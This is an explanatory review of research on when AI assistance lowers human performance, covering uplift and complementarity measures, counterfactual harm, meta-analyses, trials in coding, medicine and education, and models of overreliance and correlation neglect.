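# Can an AI system tell when its help makes a human worse off?

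## What "worse off" means, and compared with what

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to write code, read medical scans, forecast sales and do homework. In many of these uses, the system offers an answer, a draft or a recommendation, and the person decides what to do with it. This help improves the result on average, but sometimes makes it worse. For example, a doctor may abandon a correct diagnosis after reading a wrong suggestion, or a student who would have worked out a proof may copy a flawed one. An AI system that could predict such cases might withhold its help or give it in another form. To predict them, it would need to estimate how well the person would do without help and how well the same person would do with it.

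Both estimates depend on earlier choices, including what "worse off" is compared with. Researchers who study people working with AI have used more than one comparison.

### Three scores and two comparisons

Suppose a person checks 100 X-ray images for fractures. Working alone, the person gets 70 right, which is the human-alone baseline, H. The AI system alone gets 80 right, which is the AI-alone performance, A. With the system's help available, the person gets 75 right, which is the assisted outcome, T (for "team"). T covers every case in which help was available, including those in which the person ignored it.

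Uplift is T minus H, here +5. A negative uplift means the help made the person's score worse. A second measure is T minus the better of H and A, here −5 because the AI alone would have scored 80. When this second difference is positive, researchers call it complementarity, meaning that the assisted person outperforms both the unaided person and the AI alone. The person in the example is better off with the system than without it, but an employer who cared only about correct answers would do better still by using the AI alone.

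Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, call positive uplift "human augmentation" and complementarity "human-AI synergy". They describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, two of which came out differently:

| Task | H | A | T | T minus H | T minus the better of H and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example (X-rays) | 70 | 80 | 75 | +5 | −5 |
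| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

The hotel pattern is typical. On average across many experiments, people with AI help do better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in newer studies of generative AI. This shortfall shows that the teams could have done better, not that AI help makes people worse.

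Which comparison matters depends on the decision being made. Where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, A is not an option and uplift is the relevant measure. Complementarity also doesn't show whether the work is good. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that an unskilled person and an inaccurate system can achieve it if they perform less badly together than either does alone.

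A group's average can show complementarity even when no individual in the group does. Suppose two people score 60 and 90 alone and the AI scores 80. The weaker one follows the AI on everything and gets 80, while the stronger one ignores it and gets 90. Their average rises from 75 to 85, which is above the AI's 80, but neither of them beat the better of their own score and the AI's. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, defined complementarity person by person to separate this kind of sorting from real synergy. From a game in which 69 participants ordered stock for a shop, they estimated that at least 30% to 60% of players beat both benchmarks, depending on the product.

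In the same experiment, players in the human-alone baseline still saw orders recommended by a textbook formula, because managers already had such formulas before language models existed. Adding a language model's recommendation raised the average score from 0.466 to 0.534 on the study's scale. Nobody played without a recommendation, so the gain over a manager working unaided is unknown. The baseline was sensible for Baek and colleagues' purpose, but other situations may need a different one. For someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form, the realistic alternative may be a search engine, an accountant or a rival chatbot.

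### The same case with help and without

An uplift of +5 can come about in many ways. In the worked example, help rescued 15 cases that the person would have got wrong and spoiled 10 that the person would have got right:

| | Right with help | Wrong with help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong alone | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The 10 cases in the upper row are counterfactual harms, meaning that each went worse with help than it would have gone without. If the cases are patients, 10 people got a wrong reading because the doctor had assistance, even though overall accuracy rose by five points.

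Only an all-knowing observer could fill in that table. Statisticians describe the difficulty in terms of potential outcomes, an idea Jerzy Neyman introduced in the 1920s and Donald Rubin later extended. Every case has two potential outcomes, the result with help and the result without it, and only one of them happens. A doctor who misreads an X-ray with the AI's suggestion on the screen might have misread it anyway. Nobody sees the reading the doctor would have made without the suggestion, so nobody can observe the harm in a single case.

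Giving the same person the same case twice does not solve the problem, because they have already seen it by the second attempt. Some experimenters ask people to commit to an answer, then show them the AI's recommendation and let them revise. This works tolerably well for one-off judgements, although committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. Baek and colleagues could not use this method for a stock-ordering game, because each early decision changes the situation the player faces later.

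A randomised trial gets around part of the problem. It gives help in some cases and withholds it in others at random, and the difference between the two groups estimates the average uplift. But as *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, such a trial does not reveal which result with treatment belongs with which result without it. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, worked out what remains possible. If all anyone knows is that people get 70% right alone and 75% right with help, the spoiled cases could number anywhere from 0 to 25 in every hundred. (There cannot be more than 25, because only 25 went wrong with help.)

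An assistant in the middle of a conversation knows less than the trial's statistician, because it has to act before either outcome exists and often without the correct answer. Ferrario and colleagues point out that an analyst can calculate complementarity only once somebody knows the correct answer. The same is true of uplift, so any conclusion an AI system reaches about its own help while giving it is a forecast.

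### A formal definition of harm

Among philosophers the most widely accepted account of harm is the counterfactual comparative one: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had it not taken place. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the circumstances and *y* the outcome. Let *d* be a default action for comparison, *y′* an outcome that *d* might have produced, and *U* a number for how good a result is for the person, their utility. The harm is then

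h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′ | a, x, y) · max{0, U(d, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over all the outcomes *y′* that the default could have produced.

The calculation starts from what actually happened. A causal model, which describes how actions and circumstances produce outcomes, then gives the probability of each result the default action could have led to, given everything now known about the case. If a result would have been better than the actual one, the difference counts as harm; otherwise the harm is zero. The expected harm is the sum of these differences, each weighted by its probability.

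In the X-ray example, *a* is "help" and *d* is "no help". A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. A case that ended in a right answer has no harm, whatever would have happened without help. Of the 25 cases that ended in a wrong answer, 10 would have ended in a right one without help. If nothing else distinguishes the 25 cases, each has an expected harm of 10/25, or 0.4, for a total of 10.

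Benefit is defined in the same way as harm, but for gains in utility instead of losses. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in expected utility always equals expected benefit minus expected harm. For the X-rays, this is 75 − 70 = 15 − 10. The two numbers on the right can't be recovered from average accuracy or average loss (the error score that machine-learning systems are usually trained to reduce), because these averages give only the left-hand side.

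Their own example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another drug cures 80% and kills 20%, so survival is the same. But the second drug kills some patients who would have lived without it, one in ten of everyone treated, while the first kills none. Similarly, an assistant that rescued 5 X-ray cases and spoiled none would also bring the person to 75, with the same average loss as the assistant that rescued 15 and spoiled 10.

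Someone who minds harm more than missed benefit can build that preference into the objective. Richens and colleagues subtract λ (lambda) times the harm from the utility, where λ measures harm aversion. The X-ray reader scores 70 without help and 75 − 10λ with it, so help is better than no help only if λ is below 0.5. The assistant that does no harm scores 75 at any λ.

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) applied the idea to a tool that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers and requires the expert to pick from it. The shortlist can raise average accuracy by removing tempting wrong options, but it does harm when it leaves out the right answer and the expert would have found that answer alone. Using predictions from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between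 accuracy and harm. They also reversed the comparison made by Richens and colleagues, who start from a result with the system in use and ask what would have happened without it. Straitouri and colleagues start from an unaided answer and ask how the system would have affected it, so a designer can consider the harm before anyone uses the tool.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025) criticize this definition in *Counterfactual Harm*, showing that such comparisons can run in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis example, at least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds would do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched treatments whenever the switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed could go from no treatment to strong antibiotics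 and then to weak ones, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment. Sawant and Stensrud prefer an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful if it lowers average utility. Under a simple scoring of the outcomes, all three options have the same average utility, so the comparisons no longer run in a circle.

This is a good reason not to rank several kinds of help by comparing them two at a time and counting the cases harmed. It has less force against the X-ray comparison. When outcomes are only right or wrong, rescued cases minus spoiled cases always equals the uplift, so the rankings can't go in a circle. The tuberculosis puzzle also depends on a baseline that changes at every step, from no treatment to strong antibiotics and back. An assistant choosing between a full answer, a hint and silence can avoid this by measuring all three against silence.

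Silence is not always the right default, though. Richens and colleagues let the user of the formula choose the default action, and their examples show that this choice can determine whether doing nothing counts as harm. A passing stranger who does not treat a dying patient has failed to benefit the patient, but a doctor whose guidelines require treatment has harmed the patient by not treating them. If the default for an AI system is to say nothing, then by definition it can never do harm by saying nothing. But if people have come to depend on it for warnings about drug interactions, the natural default is to warn, and a missing warning can count as harm.

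### Worse by which yardstick

So far every right answer has counted the same. Suppose instead that each rescued case saves $100 and each spoiled case costs $200. The 15 rescues then save $1,500 and the 10 spoiled cases cost $2,000, so help that raised accuracy by five points has lost $500. Counting time can also turn a gain into a loss. Ferrario and colleagues object that the usual measure of complementarity ignores the deliberation, monitoring and training that the interaction requires, so help that improves results slightly but doubles the working day counts as a success.

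Assessments of an AI's help reverse most sharply when the measure is later skill rather than performance during the task. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice by 48%, but in a later exam without the AI, the students who had practised with it scored 17% lower than those who had not.

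A system that sees only assisted work could easily miss harm to people's unassisted performance. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that predictions based on people's AI-assisted performance at logic puzzles overestimated how well they did once the assistance was gone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it, and the assisted group still rated its own success higher than the control group rated its own. A person might also care about persistence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants skipped more problems after losing access to the AI.

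None of these yardsticks is correct for everyone. In the formula above, *U* stands for the preferences of the person receiving help, and Richens and colleagues note that the agent giving the help may know nothing about those preferences. A student who wants to understand calculus and a parent who wants tonight's worksheet finished can type the same request, but a complete solution would leave the student worse off and the parent better off.

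## Studies in which assisted people did worse

AI help improves people's performance on average, but results vary widely between experiments. In some randomised trials, people with help did worse than people without it, and in others they did better only while they had it.

### The average over many experiments

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers for experiments that reported scores for the human alone (H), the AI alone (A) and the assisted human (T). They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many tested more than one kind of help, so they yielded 370 results in total.

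Some experiments counted correct answers and others rated the quality of people's work. To combine the results, the reviewers converted each one to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

Assisted people did better than unassisted people, with an effect size (g) of +0.64 and a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.53 to 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person did better than about 74% of unassisted people. But assisted people did worse than the better of unassisted people and the AI alone, with a g of −0.23 and an interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

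About 94% of the variation in the first comparison reflected real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. Help may therefore have done harm in some experiments, even though the average was +0.64.

The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. When the person did, the assisted person outperformed both, with a g of +0.46 over working alone. When the AI did, the assisted person fell short of the AI by 0.54. Assisted people in those experiments still outperformed unassisted people by 0.74, more than the overall average.

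The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, assisted people did worse than the better solo performer (−0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did somewhat better (+0.19), but this figure came from only 34 results and its confidence interval included zero. About 85% of results came from decision tasks, so the overall shortfall mostly reflects those tasks. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

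These experiments may understate what people could achieve with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same set of papers and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their answers were right. It also found tentative evidence of better results in experiments that gave this feedback. Someone who uses a tool every day has more chance to find out where it fails than a volunteer in a half-hour study.

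All the experiments also predate today's models, and most used systems that classify or predict instead of generating text. There was a hint that the shortfall was disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall difference between assisted people and the better solo performer among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

The newer evidence doesn't support that. In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published results from *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents review experiments with generative AI and keep the review up to date. It covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. For T compared with H, g was +0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and for those, g for T compared with the better solo performer was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments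 reduced the shortfall to −0.20.

In the newer experiments, unlike in the 2024 review, assisted people beat unassisted people by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. People who are more capable than the AI system helping them are therefore likely to benefit less, and smaller errors by the system could leave them worse off than if they had worked alone.

The true average may be lower than +0.53. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers publish successes more readily than failures. The review left out working papers and anything not in English. AI agents extracted the numbers, and the review team checked only 30 papers at each stage. The average also doesn't cover what happens to people's skills later.

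### Worse on the task itself

One of the best-known negative results comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers to work on large open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for five years on average.

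Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They could also choose not to use AI, and screen recordings showed no AI use in about 16% of the tasks where it was allowed. The study therefore measured the effect of having help available, as in the definition of T.

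Tasks took 19% longer when AI was available, after Becker and colleagues corrected for the tasks with AI being a little harder. The raw averages differed by 34%. The extra time does not seem to have improved the work, since the quality of the submitted code was similar with and without AI.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

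These developers had a good idea of which tasks would take long, with a correlation between predicted and actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. But they misjudged the difference between the two conditions. An AI system that predicted completion times equally well could make the same mistake, because uplift is the difference between two estimates and a modest error in either can change its sign.

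The slowdown is weak evidence about how AI help affects developers today. The sixteen participants were an unusual group, experts working on code they knew intimately, and Becker and colleagues expected that people working on new projects or unfamiliar code might well save time. Coding systems have also become far more capable since early 2025, and METR has redesigned the experiment. The developers' false impression of their own speed depends less obviously on which model they used.

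The developers knew a great deal that the AI did not. In the next study, the AI was much better at the task than the people it helped, and they still did worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a persistent headache. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three groups each consulted a chatbot running a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

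The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions, but people consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Overall, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing.

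People using the chatbot did worse on one question than people using a search engine, and about the same on the other. Someone with no other source of information might have gained from the chatbot.

Bean and colleagues read the transcripts and found that some of the models' knowledge never came up. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers studied closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

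Users left more of the correct information out of their final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. In users' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct, little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The advice was also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

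Trials with doctors have found a milder version of this. Bean and colleagues cite one in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only marginally improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors did, whether or not they had its help.

The researchers also tried to predict their results by having GPT-4o play the patient. Developers use simulated users like this because they are much cheaper than recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, at least 26 percentage points more often than the real ones. Their choices of care also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

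The simulated patients also could not be used to tell which scenarios were hard for real people. Scenario scores with simulated patients were only weakly related to scores with real people for choosing the level of care, and unrelated for naming conditions. Anyone who had tuned a chatbot on these simulated patients would have expected it to help. The models date from 2024 and the simulator used one fairly simple prompt, so a newer simulator might be more accurate, but that would have to be tested against results from real people.

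The largest loss of accuracy comes from an experiment designed so that the advice would be wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They picked details that a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, some people could consult the model and others could not. Everyone could decline to answer.

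When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. In the first experiment, AI also reduced the share of questions that people declined to answer from 36% to 6%. With AI, people's confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it.

Out of every hundred questions, people got 9 right with help and would have got about 27 right alone. Help therefore changed between about 18 and 27 answers from right to wrong, a narrower range than can usually be worked out from two averages.

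In some of the experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. In the first of these, payment raised the accuracy of people with AI from 10% to 17%, and they consulted it slightly less often. People paid the same way but without AI scored 33%. In another experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does above many search results. Participants who were not paid for accuracy scored 7% with AI and 27% without it.

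The experiment measures how much damage a wrong answer does, so it doesn't show that AI advice lowers accuracy in general. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. Stronger models often answered most of the six questions correctly, and nobody has tested whether people defer as readily to a model that is usually right. If correct advice would have raised accuracy to 90%, the AI would have needed to be right on only about 23% of questions for the gains to cancel out the losses. On these six questions, though, people would have been three times as accurate if the assistant had withheld its answers.

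### Worse after the help ends

In all of these studies, the researchers measured how people did while the help was available. People can also do better with help and then worse without it, as the high-school students did in the trial by Bastani and colleagues.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu, Brian Christian and colleagues report three trials, with 1,222 people in total, that tested for this effect within a session of about 15 minutes. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. People who had lost the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who never had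 it solved 74% and skipped 11%.

That gap is probably overstated. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. They kept 185 of the 191 people with AI but only 120 of the 163 without it, so the remaining control group may have been more able than the AI group.

In the second trial, the researchers tested everyone's ability before the AI appeared and based the exclusions on that test. The gap shrank to 71% compared with 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems no longer was. In a third trial, which used reading comprehension questions, the figures were 76% and 89%, and there was a clear difference in skipping. The later loss is therefore real in these settings, but its size varies, and the first trial's figure is the least trustworthy.

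The loss seems to depend on how people used the AI. In the second trial, 61% of those with access reported using it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the later problems, compared with 76% among people who had asked for hints or clarifications and 77% in the control group. All the groups had done about equally well on the first test. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted answers may have cared less about the task from the start. The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the loss might fade within hours or grow with daily use.

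*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues at the University of Maryland, reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all the courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker statistical support. Students who were the first in their family to attend university appeared to lose more than others.

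Participation in the courses' online learning system fell even further, by 0.90 standard deviations. Students' grades also fell, which should not have happened if they had simply moved their studying to the tutor. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor drew students away from existing learning activities without improving their performance.

Random assignment is important in this field. The education professor Bartanen (2026) explains in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that an instructor's decision about using AI is correlated with many other characteristics of the instructor, the university and the course. A simple comparison of classes with and without AI would mix the effect of AI with the effects of these other differences.

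Other AI tutors have not caused this harm. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the university trial with another study by the same researcher, which found tentative evidence that a little AI-powered practice might help middle-school students who struggle with mathematics. *One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where students used the Khan Academy learning site and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their regular remedial sessions. The tutor was set up to coach students rather than give them answers. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. But practice on Khan Academy without the AI tutor produces similar gains, so the AI may have added little.

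The most encouraging field evidence comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026). Instructors in this trial built their own tools to address problems they had noticed in their classes, whereas in most trials researchers give every class the same tool. Some instructors used AI for guided practice and feedback outside class hours. Others had it play a role so that students could make decisions and see the consequences.

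Learning improved overall, but the trial was too small to show which of these uses worked. Few classes repeated the experiment in a later term, so it is unclear whether the gains would last once the novelty wore off. An instructor who designed a tool may also put more effort into getting students to use it well, which a university could not reproduce by buying the same software.

### What separates the gains from the losses

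In a stock-ordering game run by Baek and colleagues, players who saw the AI's recommendation before placing their own orders scored 0.534, beating both the AI alone (0.482) and players who saw only the textbook formula's recommendation (0.466). Judging by the patterns in the 2024 review, the game was a poor candidate for complementarity, because it was a decision task and the AI was slightly stronger than the people.

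The players helped by correcting for orders that never arrived, which the AI sometimes failed to notice. In another version of the game, the AI placed the orders and players could only give it general guidance every four periods. The average score was then 0.464, no better than the AI achieved alone. Whether the same people and the same AI produced a gain thus depended on who made the final decision. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between separate studies, which differ in many ways at once.

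The studies that report all three scores can still rule out one simple explanation, that help works when the AI is better than the person and fails when it is worse. The table includes the hotel review and bird tasks from the worked comparison, and all scores are out of 100.

| Task | H | A | T | T minus H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 |
| Classifying bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 |
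| Ordering stock (H includes a formula's advice) | 46.6 | 48.2 | 53.4 | +6.8 |
| Naming a relevant medical condition (H includes web searches) | at most 48 | 94.9 | under 34.5 | negative |
| Recalling details of films | 27.5 | about 0 | 9.2 | −18.3 |

The AI had by far its largest lead over people in the medical study, where uplift was negative, and it was weaker than the people at classifying birds, where uplift was positive. Both reviews found that the AI's strength relative to people matters on average, but it would be a poor predictor of uplift in a particular case.

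One difference between the studies is how much of the problem the AI was given. It had the full text of each hotel review and the full image of each bird, but in the medical study it had only what users thought to mention. Its score on complete descriptions therefore greatly overstated how much it could help them. METR's developers may have had a similar problem, since they reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

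Another difference is whether people had a way to judge the advice. The stock-ordering players could compare a recommendation with the deliveries and sales they had seen, but someone who does not remember the colour of a uniform has nothing to check the AI's answer against. The *AutoAnalysis* results fit this loosely, since Vaccaro and colleagues found larger uplift in experiments where the AI explained its answers. But their 2024 review found no such effect, and they treat the newer result as a lead for future experiments. They also found larger uplift where the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task, and there the combination also did better relative to whichever of the two performed better alone.

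In the studies of learning, the most consistent difference is between getting answers and getting guidance. In the fractions trial, people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* notes that in the trial by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor designed to support students' own work prevented part of the later loss. The Tennessee tutor also coached its students but produced only small gains, so guidance may do more to prevent harm than to improve learning.

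People's own impressions don't show which of the two groups a study belongs to. The developers in METR's study believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, and the participants in the film study were most confident when they were least accurate. A system that relied on asking users whether it had helped would have recorded a success in both studies.

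## Why accurate help can lower performance

An ideal decision-maker would never lose accuracy, on average, by receiving advice. A doctor who knows how reliable the AI is, how reliable their own judgement is, and how often both are wrong together can always ignore the AI and do as well as they would alone, so they will follow it only where that improves their chances of being right. They may still do worse in single cases, because even well-weighed evidence is sometimes misleading. Even the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues chose, on which the AI was almost always wrong, would not have lowered an ideal decision-maker's accuracy, since they would have known to ignore its answers.

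Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, express this as an equation. For several standard measures of error, including squared error,

reduction in error from help = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is how much seeing the advice would reduce the ideal user's error, given what they already knew. The behavioural penalty measures how far the real person's decisions are from the ideal user's. Neither can be negative, so help does harm exactly when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

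The equation assumes that people gather the same evidence with or without help. Informative advice can lower accuracy if people use it badly or if it leads them to put less effort into their own work.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means ignoring it when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

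Take again the person who gets 70 of 100 X-rays right alone and the AI that gets 80 right. Suppose they disagree on 30 images, with the AI right on 20 of these and the person right on 10. If the person accepts a share g of the good advice and a share b of the bad advice, their score is

T = 70 + 20g − 10b

Only overreliance subtracts from the score. Underreliance contributes to a loss indirectly, by leaving fewer rescued cases to offset the spoiled ones. To fall below 70, this person would have to accept bad advice at more than twice the rate they accept good advice. A weaker AI can cause a loss much more easily. If the AI were right on only 10 of the 30 disagreements, following it on a random half of them would lower the person's score by 5 points.

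The score alone doesn't show how well someone uses advice, as *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out. A person who accepts all the advice scores 80, the same as a person who accepts half the good advice and none of the bad.

Some studies separately count failures to use correct advice and cases of following wrong advice. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined people checking whether cases met the requirements for default judgments, which courts can issue when a defendant fails to respond. Reviewers with AI caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI advice missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

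Reducing one error can increase the other. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes research in which contrastive explanations, which give reasons for more than one answer, reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. In the formula, b and g both decrease, and the score may rise or fall.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse advice by mistaking agreement for confirmation. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A single flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, flags from both mean an 83.1% chance.

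Now suppose the AI reads the same scans as the doctor and flags exactly the same people. Its agreement adds no information, so a patient flagged by both still has a 6.5% chance of disease. A doctor who assumed the two readings were independent would put the chance at 83%.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found it in many participants in laboratory experiments. They scored people from 0 for handling overlapping evidence correctly to 1 for ignoring the overlap entirely. The median was 0.68 when the pieces of evidence overlapped and 0.05 when they were independent. Higher stakes barely changed the result (0.65), but the median fell to 0.00 in a simpler version of the task. Individuals also differed widely, and the median was only 0.39 in one variant of the main experiment.

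A doctor using an AI has a harder task than these participants, because the doctor usually can't see which features of the scan the AI relied on. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five senior radiologists.

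The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve it. Confident predictions from the AI made radiologists more accurate, and uncertain ones made them less accurate. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure but lowered the accuracy of those who were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained these results. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same image. Only the second error can make help harmful, because someone who counts shared evidence twice can move past the right conclusion. Someone whose only error is giving good advice too little weight moves part of the way towards that conclusion, so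 an ideal user would also have made any resulting change of mind.

### A model of overlap and trust

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out how much damage double-counting does for yes-or-no questions. The paper has the same six authors as the one by Amin and colleagues, and adds a measure of trust.

In the model, evidence is a collection of cues, such as a shadow on an X-ray or an entry in a patient's history. Each cue points towards the right answer on average, with some random error. The person's or AI's capability is the number of cues they have multiplied by how informative each cue is. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

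Two further quantities describe the person's behaviour. Awareness is the fraction of the overlap the person allows for, from 0 to 1. Trust is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence divided by the correct weight for the overlap they perceive, so full trust is 1.

Let p be the person's capability, m the AI's (m for "machine") and s the overlap. If the person gives weight u to their own evidence and v to the AI's, their accuracy is Φ(r), where

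r = (u·p + v·m) / √(2·(u²·p + v²·m + 2·u·v·s·m))

and Φ(r) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below r. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the combined evidence favours the right answer, and the bottom measures how much it varies by chance. Shared cues increase this variation through the last term.

The ideal weights are u = (p − s·m)/(p − s²·m) and v = p·(1 − s)/(p − s²·m). A real person's weights come from the same expressions, with s multiplied by awareness and the resulting v multiplied by trust. Someone who ignores the overlap and trusts the AI fully has u = v = 1.

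Suppose such a person has capability 1, which gives an accuracy of 76.0% alone. With an AI of capability 0.3 and overlap 0.9, r is 1.3/√(2 × 1.84), or 0.678, and accuracy is 75.1%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| AI's capability | AI alone | Person with AI, overlap 0.9 | Person with AI, overlap 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | 76.5% |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
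| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

At high overlap, the AI with capability 0.3 does more damage than the AI with capability 0.1, even though it is more accurate. At low overlap, both help.

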